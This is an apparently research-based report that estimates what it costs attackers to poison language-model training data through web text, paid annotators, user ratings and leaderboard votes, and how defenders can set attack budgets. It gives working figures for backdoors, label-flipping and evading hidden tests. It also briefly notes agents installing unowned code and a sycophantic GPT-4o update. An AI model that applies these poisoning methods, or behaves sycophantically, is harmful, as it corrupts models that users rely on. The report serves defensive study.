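To test its effect, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on Chinese text and then ordinary fine-tuning in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The extra training was late and concentrated, and the model had previously been trained on little Chinese, so the same 6,400 articles would probably have far less effect in an ordinary pretraining mix.

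Commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from the state articles, which suggests the phrases were in their training data. The models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In a 2026 follow-up, co-author Solomon Messing found that newer models completed such phrases even more often. The difference between languages could have other causes, including ordinary Chinese writing about China, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own. They also think the influence on models has so far been unintentional. If so, it indicates what a state could do deliberately but isn't itself data poisoning, which requires intent.

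### Scammers' web addresses in generated code

Criminals may have come closer to a real attack. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code the chatbot had written. The code sent the user's wallet key to a scammer's web address. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across several popular developer sites, which made both people and AI systems more likely to find it.

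Chen and colleagues tested how common the problem was by using scam pages to write ordinary-looking programming requests, which they gave to four models without search. On average, 4.24% of the code the models wrote contained a malicious address. They then collected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025, which produced malicious code between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. Those higher rates apply only to requests chosen because they had already worked, so a typical programmer would see far lower rates.

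The researchers conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. That is the most likely explanation, though a model could also guess a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. It is unclear how many scammers intended to influence models. Most may have wanted only to fool people who found the pages through a search engine.

### What the lack of confirmed backdoors means

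None of these cases involves a hidden trigger. Carlini and colleagues looked for tampering in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. Perhaps attackers have easier ways to get what they want, or perhaps some backdoors have worked and nobody has noticed.

Attackers have alternatives to poisoning training data. Someone who poisons web text must wait months for a developer to train on it, has little control over which model it reaches and may never learn whether it worked. A false page can much sooner influence a chatbot that searches the web. AI agents also act on what they read. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (August 2026) quoted a report that documentation on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many agents installed automatically. An attacker can also alter an open model directly and offer it for download.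 The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear tampered with one in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly.

The absence of reported attacks is better evidence that none succeeded if successful attacks are likely to become public. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming public, ten successful backdoors would all stay hidden with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the absence of reports would be weak evidence that there had been none. If the chance were one in two, the probability would be only 0.1%. Users would probably notice a popular chatbot that produced gibberish or endorsed an odd claim in many ordinary conversations, so the absence of reports is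 fairly good evidence against large attacks of that kind, but little evidence against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

The two explanations may also fit different attackers. Criminals who want money soon have good reason to prefer attacks through retrieval or tampered models. An intelligence service can wait years and would take the most care to stay hidden.

Developers could measure how likely they are to find a backdoor by having one team plant backdoors in test models and another team look for them. If the searchers found most of the planted backdoors but none in released models, that would be evidence that attackers are using other methods. If developers reported that they had removed many documents pairing the same strange phrase with the same behaviour, that would show that attackers consider training data worth the effort, and make it more likely that some had succeeded.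 Outsiders can already look for such patterns in open datasets like Olmo 3's. Researchers could also place harmless marked text on websites whose owners agree, then check whether later models have learned it.

### What volunteers and states can place

The campaigns do give some idea of how much text different groups can get into training data.

| Source of the text | Amount found | Where |
|---|---|---|
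| Poison Fountain and two tarpits | 564 documents | Common Crawl |
| Pravda network, in English | About 40,000 pages | Common Crawl |
| Chinese state-scripted or selected news | 3.1 million documents | Chinese part of CulturaX |
| Russian state media, in English | 8.26 million pages | FineWeb |

The last figure comes from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) and counts a page again each time it appears in a new crawl. Removing these repeats would roughly halve the paper's worldwide total, from 118 million articles to 58 million.

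Volunteers have placed more than 250 documents in Common Crawl, and the number is probably higher because Zhang and colleagues traced only three disclosed addresses. But few of those documents may survive a developer's filters, and they wouldn't all train a model to behave the same way. An organised group that agreed on a single trigger could be more dangerous with the same amount of text.

States can supply a larger share of training data than the attacker's budget in many proofs. The state-scripted and selected news makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 16 times a budget of 0.1%. Smaller languages are more exposed. State media from all countries together supplied 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in its multilingual companion.

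A state's share can also grow because other publishers withdraw. Among English state-media pages, the proportion from outlets under government editorial control rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% a year later. Li and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to independent broadcasters blocking AI crawlers. For every year, they used 2025 labels, which count the US agency behind Voice of America as government-controlled. With 2022 labels, the 2025 figure is 82%.

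A limit on money does little to constrain either group. Volunteers donate their time and servers. Governments have already paid for their state media to reach human audiences, so having it copied into a training set costs them almost nothing more.

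## What does it cost to corrupt paid annotation and user feedback?

An attacker can't change preference labels by putting text on the web. To flip a label, the attacker needs either a job as an annotator, which pays a wage, or an account, usually free, on a product whose maker trains on its users' ratings.

### How developers buy human judgements

Many developers buy annotation from vendors that recruit gig workers online. These workers write prompts, rate chatbot answers, correct mistakes and mark unsafe replies. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, has run two platforms for this work, Remotasks and Outlier. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among Scale AI's past customers.

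To join, a worker gives a name, address and phone number, submits identity and tax documents, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Vendors automate these steps to hire quickly.

Pay depends on the worker's country and skills. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an older article, reports pay from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the US. Cheapism, a consumer website, describes more recent adverts offering $50 an hour to generalists and up to $350 to medical specialists. Actual earnings can be much lower. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a language specialist in Portugal who earned roughly the minimum wage at Outlier, and less after counting meetings and training.

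Vendors rarely publish what they pay per comparison or how many people judge each pair, so the calculations below use assumed figures for both.

### Sold accounts and paid spam

Outlier pays more in rich countries, so workers elsewhere have a reason to use someone else's identity. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as buyers and account owners. One seller offered them an Indian account for $25. Another asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded another $30 and another $50. The reporters paid $100 and never received the account.

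Account owners also rent out their accounts for a share of the pay. When the reporters advertised for workers and offered 40% of an account's earnings, a Kenyan applicant replied that the owner of his Canadian account gave him 50%.

Some of the people the reporters met claimed to operate on a larger scale. One said he prepared ten fake accounts a day for work. Another, who managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts and that he didn't know why. The reporters couldn't verify these claims, and at least one seller was a thief. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered real or fake accounts.

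Workers with genuine accounts can also submit worthless work. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by *Inc.* magazine into a Scale AI project for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, according to internal documents, contributors flooded the project with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many spammers still collected their pay, and that some came back after Scale AI had removed them. One recalled managers putting 800 spammers into a single team. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it removed spam before customers received the data.

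Vendors can also punish the wrong people. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes project files that Scale AI had left open to the public. Some labelled workers as "cheating", and others listed workers as "mistakenly banned".

### Annotators who let a model do the work

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. More recently, several contractors training OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

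Nobody appears to have published a recent rate for the labelling vendors. The best measurements come from online surveys, which also pay strangers small sums for their judgements. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and home state. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Running the agent cost about five cents for a survey that would pay a person $1.50.

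The survey company Prolific has tried to measure how common such agents are. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector.

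Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 hidden tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to samples from seven platforms. At least one of the five most reliable tests was failed by 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of the Prolific sample and 41% of the MTurk sample. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

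These tests are designed to find software that fills in a whole survey, and may miss people who take single answers from a chatbot. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that many more people get some help from a chatbot than hand over the whole task, though trying to copy or paste doesn't prove that they used one.

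### Fraud for income is not steering

The people in these cases seem to have wanted money. A spammer tries to finish as many tasks as possible and doesn't care which answer wins. If spammers pick answers at random, about half of their labels are right, and the wrong ones don't push the model in any particular direction. Randomly flipping labels barely affected Shi and colleagues' reward models, so spam can cost a vendor a lot of money without harming the model much.

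An attacker who wants to steer a model has to push many labels the same way. There seems to be no publicly documented case of paid annotators coordinating to do this. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because vendors look for sloppy work and shared identities, and a careful infiltrator's work would mostly be good.

Labels from chatbots can also unintentionally skew the data in one direction. Westwood points out that inattentive people add random noise to a survey, whereas language models add a systematic bias. If a thousand annotators paste their comparisons into the same chatbot, their labels will all reflect its preferences. The annotators will also agree with each other so often that a vendor might mistake them for its best workers.

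### An infiltrator earns money

For a paid annotator, the price c in the formula K = pM/c can be negative, because the company pays for every label, including the false ones. An infiltrator's net cost is roughly

(accounts × price per account) + labels × (cost of producing a label − pay per label).

In the earlier example of 100,000 preference pairs, with at most 500 from each annotator, an attacker needs two accounts to flip 1,000 pairs. If each pair takes five minutes and the job pays $25 an hour, the work takes 83 hours and earns about $2,080. Buying two accounts at $70 each would cost $140. An attacker who instead rented the accounts for 50% to 60% of the pay would keep $830 to $1,040.

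Someone who flips every label is fairly easy to catch. An attacker who flips only one label in ten to avoid detection would need more accounts and more time (20 accounts and 833 hours of work), but would also earn more, about $20,800.

Survey researchers often argue that good defences make fraud unprofitable. The Research Live opinion piece *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* says that fraud is profitable only at scale, which well-run platforms prevent by limiting each person to one account and controlling the supply of tasks. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about the one agent that always evaded their tests. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid participants $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person.

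That would stop someone who wants an income, but not someone who wants to change the result. At a loss of $5.23 each, 1,000 undetected responses would cost $5,230, which is trivial for a state or a large company.

A limit on money therefore says almost nothing about how many labels an attacker can corrupt. The number is at most

K = accounts that escape detection × labels allowed per account.

With a limit of 500 labels per account, the 40 accounts that Outlier reportedly blocked could have produced 20,000 labels, or a fifth of the example dataset. The timing of a ban also matters, because if the vendor keeps the account's earlier labels, the ban only stops the attack from growing.

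Identity checks are the main limit on how many accounts an attacker can get. Zhang and colleagues studied enrolment on platforms with low failure rates and concluded that the platforms' procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Buying or renting real people's accounts avoids some of these checks, but the attacker then has to find willing owners and trust them. Stricter checks may also conflict with privacy law. Hetzscholdt reports that the privacy group noyb objects to Outlier's tracking of workers and its biometric identity checks (*On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, 2026).

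### Asking several people to judge each pair

A company can show each pair to several annotators and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that a fraction q of annotators collude, that the company assigns pairs at random, and that honest annotators always choose the better answer. With three votes, the colluders win if at least two of the three belong to them, which has probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

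If 10% of annotators collude (q = 10%), they would corrupt, on average, 10% of the pairs that get a single label. With a majority of three votes, this falls to 2.8%. With five votes, the colluders need at least three, and it falls to 0.9%.

These percentages understate the protection, because an attacker who buys more labels must also hire more people. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, backdooring a model through DPO required corrupting roughly 1% of the preference pairs. The table shows how many colluders an attacker would need to corrupt that share of 100,000 pairs if each person may supply at most 500 labels.

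| Labels per pair | Annotators hired | Colluders needed to corrupt 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 600 | About 35 |
| 5 | 1,000 | About 106 |

Collecting three labels per pair triples the company's bill but raises the number of colluders needed about 18-fold. That increase depends on assigning tasks at random. If colluders can choose their tasks, or if managers put a group of them on one project, their share of that project may be far above 10%. At 30%, they would win 22% of three-person votes.

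Honest annotators also disagree, and majority votes give much less protection to the pairs they disagree on. The table shows how often the attacker's preferred answer wins if 30% of honest annotators would choose it too.

| Pair | Colluders | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Contested | None | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
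| Contested | 10% | 37% | 30.9% | 26.7% |

Extra votes shrink the colluders' effect on the clear pair from 10 percentage points to less than one. They increase it from 7 points to more than 10 on the contested pair, where the colluders need only add to votes that honest people already cast.

Close elections are vulnerable for the same reason. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. Reasonable people also disagree about many of the questions that matter most for alignment, such as whether an answer is too preachy or a refusal too cautious. An attacker can therefore shift a model's style or politics more easily than they can get annotators to approve obviously harmful answers.

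### What hidden test questions catch

Companies can also include in each annotator's work some pairs whose correct answer they already know, and dismiss annotators who get too many wrong. Suppose an annotator's 500 pairs include 20 of these hidden tests, and the company requires correct answers on at least 16 of them. A spammer who picks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing.

Testing is much less effective against steering. An otherwise accurate annotator who flips a random tenth of the pairs gets about two tests wrong and has a 96% chance of passing. If the attacker flips only pairs that contain a secret trigger, no test will include it, and the attacker will score the same as an honest worker. A company can improve its odds by writing tests about the subjects an attacker is most likely to care about. For example, tests with harmful requests would catch an annotator who always prefers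 the compliant answer.

Evidence from surveys suggests that ordinary checks often fail even against people who only want money. Pew Research Center (2026) says standard checks, such as flagging people who answer too fast, miss most bogus respondents. Many trap questions also miss them and confuse honest people.

Zhang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but they depend on keeping the tests secret. Experts who hadn't seen the survey built six agents to beat it, and the tests caught all six every time. The agent that always escaped detection was built by someone who had seen the tests and could practise on them. Detection was also less reliable when a person helped the agent, and one commercial agent with such help passed a third of the time. An annotator who consults a chatbot is in a similar position.

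Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests. A labelling company would also have to keep them private, which is difficult with thousands of contractors. Ticong reports that outsiders could edit some of the files Scale AI left open to the public. An attacker who could change a project's instructions could get the labels they wanted from honest annotators, and limiting the number of labels per account would not help. There is no sign that anyone did this.

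Another common check compares annotators with each other. It can expose one person who often disagrees with the rest, but a group that votes together makes its own labels look reliable. The check may also remove honest people with minority views, which would leave colluders with a larger share of the remaining votes.

### Ratings from users

Companies with a popular chatbot can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days and later said that it had added a training signal based on users' ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

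Users sometimes like answers that agree with them, and the training rewarded such answers. The incident shows that ratings can change the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the bias came from ordinary users, not an attack, so the incident doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) simulates an attack by a user who can choose the prompt and the rating but can't write the answer. The attacker uses prompts that make the model give a false answer some of the time, then rates the false answers up and the correct ones down. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of trials, so this way of getting false answers isn't limited to weak models.

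The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. They mostly used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. The table shows how often the model then gave the attacker's answer to new questions.

| What the attacker planted | Training | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | KTO | 65%, up from 5% | Almost no effect |
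| False financial news | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Facts about an invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The striking multiple-choice results exaggerate the danger, because users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between a true statement and a false one. On open-ended questions, the false facts almost never appeared, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, the attacker's answer appeared 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely to do so. The numbers with DPO are far lower than those with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable.

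The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned ratings had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time after the researchers added 10,000 clean ones. However, most of the clean ratings were unrelated to financial news, and honest ratings on that subject might have weakened the attack.

One person could submit 200 ratings in less than three and a half hours, at a minute each. But companies don't say which ratings they train on. If a company used one in a thousand, the attacker would have to submit about 200,000 to get 200 into the training data. If it also counted no more than 50 from each account, the attacker would need 4,000 accounts. As with paid annotation, the company can control both the share of ratings it uses and the number it counts per account, and neither depends much on the attacker's money.

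A company can also discard ratings on prompts that already contain the answer, since honest users seldom write such prompts. This would block the simplest version of the attack, though Hillel and colleagues didn't test it. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that researchers can't see.

### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

The most detailed figures on false votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes rank models and don't train them directly, but they are the same kind of judgement as a preference label. The site turns them into a score Q for each model, using the formula

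P(model i beats model j) = σ( (Q_i − Q_j)/s ),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss and s sets the scale.

To help one model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy using simple statistics about word choice. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's 1.7 million votes. An interaction in the table is any comparison the attacker requests, including those where the target model doesn't appear and the attacker doesn't vote.

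| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The 696 votes that took a model from second to first place were only 0.04% of all votes but equal to 3.5% of the votes that model had already received. Models with more votes are generally harder to move, so the second percentage better reflects the difficulty of the attack.

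*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. All the scores depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank, for example by lowering a rival just above it. The attacker therefore uses every comparison. In an idealised test, 20,000 false votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the target. The method raised models by five or six places even when the target never appeared in a comparison.

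Huang and colleagues also worked out what such an attack costs. For N interactions, with at most m per account, the total is

⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an interaction + cost of learning to recognise the target.

Without any defences, one account is enough and interactions are almost free, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for recognising the target. The site has always had some defences, so this was never the real price. If the site limited each account to 100 interactions, an attacker who needs 45,000 interactions would have to get 450 accounts. If it also ignored votes on previously used prompts, the attacker would have to prepare for every new prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving a model from second to first would then cost about $99,000, plus the price of the accounts.

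Detecting false votes by their pattern is less dependable. The site can compare each user's choices with those of ordinary users, but an attacker can look ordinary by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target isn't involved. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly scrambled ranking to expose anyone who copies it, which would also make the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues tried deleting votes that contradicted the expected result, but their attack still gained six or seven places under the strictest filter.

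In early 2025, Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. It was adding logins and more tests for bots. The researchers accept that these measures can't stop a wealthy attacker who hires many real people to vote, since each would have a genuine account and could behave normally most of the time.

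## Which budget should a defender assume?

A defender needs to assume a separate attack budget for each route into the data, based on what attackers can reach. A company that buys preference labels can count the people who supply them, while one that trains on a web crawl can only estimate how many pages an attacker could insert. The defender then has to compare each budget with how many bad examples have changed a model in experiments and how many a defence can certify against.

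### From attempts to a budget

The formula K = pM/c assumes that the attacker can spend all the money, but access often runs out first. If L is the most attempts an attacker can make before running out of pages, accounts or time, the expected number of poisoned examples is

K = p × min(M/c, L).

In paid annotation, attempts cost the attacker nothing or even earn them money, so only L matters. For adverts, p is close to zero, so neither limit matters.

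The expected number of surviving comments is still too low to use as the budget. The defender should use the survival rate that a well-informed attacker could achieve, which may be several times the average, and should allow for luck. Suppose an attacker publishes 6,300 comments in 63 groups of 100, and each group survives or fails as a whole because its pages run on the same software. If 4% survive on average, the expected number is about 250, but there is an 8% chance that none survive and an 11% chance that 500 or more do. A budget of 250 would be too small 46% of the time, compared with 4% for a budget of 500.

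If the resulting budget is below the certified number, the guarantee holds against the attacker. If it is above the number that has changed a model in experiments, a known attack is within the attacker's budget, and the defender needs a control that lowers p or L. If it is between the two, the defender has neither a proof of safety nor a demonstrated attack.

The number of poisoned documents needed in experiments also depends on the attacker's goal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 could teach a frontier model to steal data. The coding-agent backdoor worked well only with about 500,000. A cautious defender should still plan around 250 until somebody tests harder goals on larger models, which seem to learn more from each example.

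### What limits the attacker on each route

Domain prices are the easiest costs to check, and the evidence for the other routes is weaker. *INFERMAL* (2025) examined 14,500 domains registered for malicious purposes. Registration prices ranged from $0.78 to $69, and nearly half were $2 or less, well below the $10 used in earlier estimates.

| Route | Limiting resource | Cost evidence | Natural unit of the budget | Strength of evidence | Control that enforces a limit |
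|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Domains for sale that host listed files | $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M | Domains | Strong for image lists in 2022–23, weak for web text | Hashes for listed files; a minimum age and a cap per domain for new text |
| Timed edits | Time before a revert, and edits per account | Editing is free; up to 6.5% of edits reach a dump | Edits per snapshot | Moderate: real edit histories, but an older dump system | A delay before use, or copying in random order |
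| Comments | Crawled pages that accept comments | No reliable price; about 6,300 published comments for 250 documents | Websites that carry the text | Moderate: real pages, but one set of filters and no live posting | Removing comments or filtering them separately |
| Paid annotation | Accounts that pass identity checks | Sellers asked $25 to $70 or more, and the work pays | Annotators | Weak: unverified sellers and no known case of steering | Identity checks, a cap on labels, and several labels per pair |
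| User feedback | Accounts, and the share of ratings used | Accounts are usually free | Accounts | Weak: small simulations, and companies keep their methods private | A cap per account and random sampling of ratings |

### A hobbyist and an organised group

The next table applies the method to a hobbyist with $100 and a group with $7 million, roughly what Infoblox thinks one criminal group has spent on expired domains. A dagger (†) marks a number assumed for illustration. The web-text rows use $10† per domain, free† hosting, 65† crawled pages per domain and 4%† survival. The annotation row uses a dataset of 100,000† pairs with one† label each and a cap of 500† labels per account. In the last row, the company counts 50† ratings per account and trains on one in a thousand† of them.

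| Route | Enough in experiments | Hobbyist with $100 | Group with $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains on an image list | 1,000 images per target | About 41,000 images, for $60 | Up to 2.9 million images |
| Web text on the attacker's own domains | 250 documents (gibberish) | 10 domains: 26 documents | 10,000† domains: 26,000 documents |
| Timed edits | 250 documents (gibberish) | 100† edits: 6 or 7 articles | 10,000† edits: 650 articles |
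| Comments | 250 documents (gibberish) | 1,000† comments: 40 documents | 1.7 million† comments: 68,000 documents |
| Paid annotation | About 1,000 pairs (DPO backdoor) | One account: 500 pairs | 40† accounts: 20,000 pairs |
| User feedback | 100 to 200 ratings | 10† accounts: less than one rating | 100,000† accounts: 5,000 ratings |

The image figures apply only to someone who downloads the list without checking hashes, and they use prices and availability from 2022 and 2023.

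On web text, a hobbyist who spends $100 across all three routes would produce about 73 documents, which falls short of 250. But the gap is small in dollars. At $2 a domain, the same $100 buys 50 domains and about 130 documents, and another $100 would take the total past 250.

The hobbyist does better as an annotator. A single account could flip 0.5% of the pairs, the share at which Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and colleagues reported harmful behaviour. But many annotators can't plant a backdoor, because the trigger has to be in the prompt and they only compare answers to prompts that somebody else wrote.

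The group could place more than 250 documents through every text route. It could even afford the coding-agent backdoor, which takes 500,000 documents. At 2.6 surviving documents per domain, that would require about 192,000 domains, which cost $1.9 million at $10 each. The group would also face two serious obstacles that have little to do with money. It would have to run about 19 times as many domains as the group Infoblox describes, and get half a million related documents past the filters.

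For preference labels, $7 million would buy 100,000 accounts at $70 each, but the example dataset needs only 200 annotators. The number of accounts that pass the vendor's checks is therefore a better basis for the budget than money. According to an unverified report, Outlier blocked 40 accounts run by one person, so 40 is a reasonable starting point. If the company assigns work at random and honest annotators agree on the better answer, taking the majority of three labels would cut the 20,000 corrupted pairs in the table to about 1,270, and a majority of five would cut them to about 60.

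### An insider at an annotation vendor

A defender has to base the budget on who can write to the file. An annotator can flip only the labels on their own account, but a project manager who can edit the finished file can change all 100,000 labels, and no voting scheme can certify against someone who controls most of the data. If each annotator's software signs a label on submission and the developer receives a copy directly, the manager can't alter the label later without leaving a trace. The manager could still corrupt the instructions that honest annotators follow, so the developer should sign those too.

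A developer can also pay a second vendor to relabel a random sample, which works well on pairs with an obvious answer but poorly on matters of taste. Suppose the manager has flipped 1%† of the pairs. If every pair had one clearly better answer, relabelling 300 pairs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one flip. But if the two vendors would normally disagree on 25%† of pairs, the flips would raise the disagreement rate only to 25.5%, and the developer would have to relabel about 30,000 pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors.

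Insiders who write fine-tuning examples need far fewer poisoned ones. Between 50 and 90 were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo, and Muhamed and colleagues often succeeded with two to five well-chosen examples in small datasets. A cap of 500 examples might be sensible for comparisons but would be useless for written answers.

### Choosing what to count

Attack budgets are still usually stated as a share of the training data. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives 1% as a typical value. A slide by Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy of attacks, mentions failures from poisoning only about 0.001%. That share is about 21,700 pages in Common Crawl's September 2026 archive, but one pair in a set of 100,000 preference pairs.

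A budget stated as a share of the data suits attacks on ordinary behaviour if the defender counts only the relevant examples. NIST describes attacks on a subpopulation, meaning one kind of input, where the number of poisoned samples needed is proportional to the subpopulation's size.

For an invented trigger, a fixed count is more realistic, but the defender must also check which changes the count covers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers certificates against an attacker who replaces up to n training samples, but assumes that each replacement stays in the same training batch as the original. An attacker who adds pages to a crawl may change the contents of many later batches, so such a certificate wouldn't cover this attack even if n were large enough.

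A limit per source or contributor is usually the best budget to assume. The developer can enforce it, and it allows stronger guarantees than a limit on the number of examples, as long as attackers can't easily get more identities.

Estimating an attack's cost in dollars is useful mainly for comparing attack routes. A dataset's makers can learn from it that buying expired domains is cheap and that a hash check is worth adding. But a dollar budget doesn't work as the main limit in an attack model when the attacker gets paid, has volunteers, or already owns a media network.

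None of these limits is enough if the defender applies it to each training stage separately, a mistake Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". To set a joint limit, the defender can count how many SFT examples and preference pairs the same people could supply, then test the most damaging way to divide their effort between the two.

Voting could enforce a joint limit too. The developer would assign each contributor to one of S parts, keep that assignment for both SFT and DPO, and train a separate model on each part through both stages. Someone who contributed to both stages could then change only one vote. In the earlier example with 21 models, two hostile contributors could not overturn a vote of 13 to 8, even if they contributed to both stages. The guarantee would still take the pretrained model as given, and nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

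### How many false identities defeat a cap

A cap limits how much each source can contribute, so an attacker needs enough sources to reach the target. The table gives the number of false identities needed, at $2 to $10† per domain, $70† per annotator account and $1† per user account. The domain rows assume that the attacker can fill the quota on every domain with documents that pass the filters.

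| Attacker's target | Cap | False identities needed | Cost of the identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 web documents | 10† per domain | 25 | $50 to $250 |
| 250 web documents | 1† per domain | 250 | $500 to $2,500 |
| 1,000 preference pairs, one label each | 500† per annotator | 2 | $140 |
| 1,000 preference pairs, one label each | 100† per annotator | 10 | $700 |
| 1,000 preference pairs, majority of three | 500† per annotator | About 35 | $2,500 |
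| 1,000 preference pairs, majority of three | 100† per annotator | About 177 | $12,400 |
| 200 ratings, with one in a thousand† used | 50† per user | 4,000 | $4,000 |

Limiting the number of documents taken from each domain is a weak defense because domains are cheap. It also reduces the developer's training data. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers 33.1 million domains, so a limit of one document per domain would leave at most 33.1 million documents, less than 1% of the number in Olmo 3's final mix. As a compromise, a developer could limit only new or little-known domains, but an attacker could then post on established ones.

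Caps work better on annotators, especially when several people label each pair. If the cap drops from 500 labels to 100, the company must hire five times as many people, and the attacker needs about five times as many accounts to keep the same share of the votes. But the vendor must check each new hire's identity, and if it relaxes those checks to recruit faster, the lower cap may make the data less safe.

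Companies that sell domains have faced the same problem. *INFERMAL* found 4,423 discounted prices limited to one domain per purchase. The paper argues that such limits probably don't deter attackers who can create accounts automatically. Defenders should therefore base the number of identities in a budget mainly on how hard the checks are to pass, and secondarily on price.

### Records and holding periods

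A developer can't apply a cap without knowing where each example came from. A provenance record should identify the website or account, the time of collection and any later changes to the text. Processing can easily lose this information. If a model rewrites a web page, for example, the new version should keep a record of the original page's domain, or an attacker's text will no longer count towards that domain's cap.

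Records also make it possible to remove data after an attacker is discovered. If a vendor bans an account in March, the developer can delete the labels it supplied in January, provided that training hasn't started. A holding period, meaning a delay between collecting data and using it, gives the vendor time to find bad accounts. With J false accounts, a cap of m labels each, and a share d(t) of those accounts detected within time t, the budget becomes

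K = J × m × (1 − d(t)).

If an attacker controls 40 accounts that each submit 500 labels, detecting half the accounts before training would cut the attacker's budget from 20,000 labels to 10,000. Developers can estimate the detection rate, d(t), by paying trusted testers to open fake accounts and counting how many the vendor catches.

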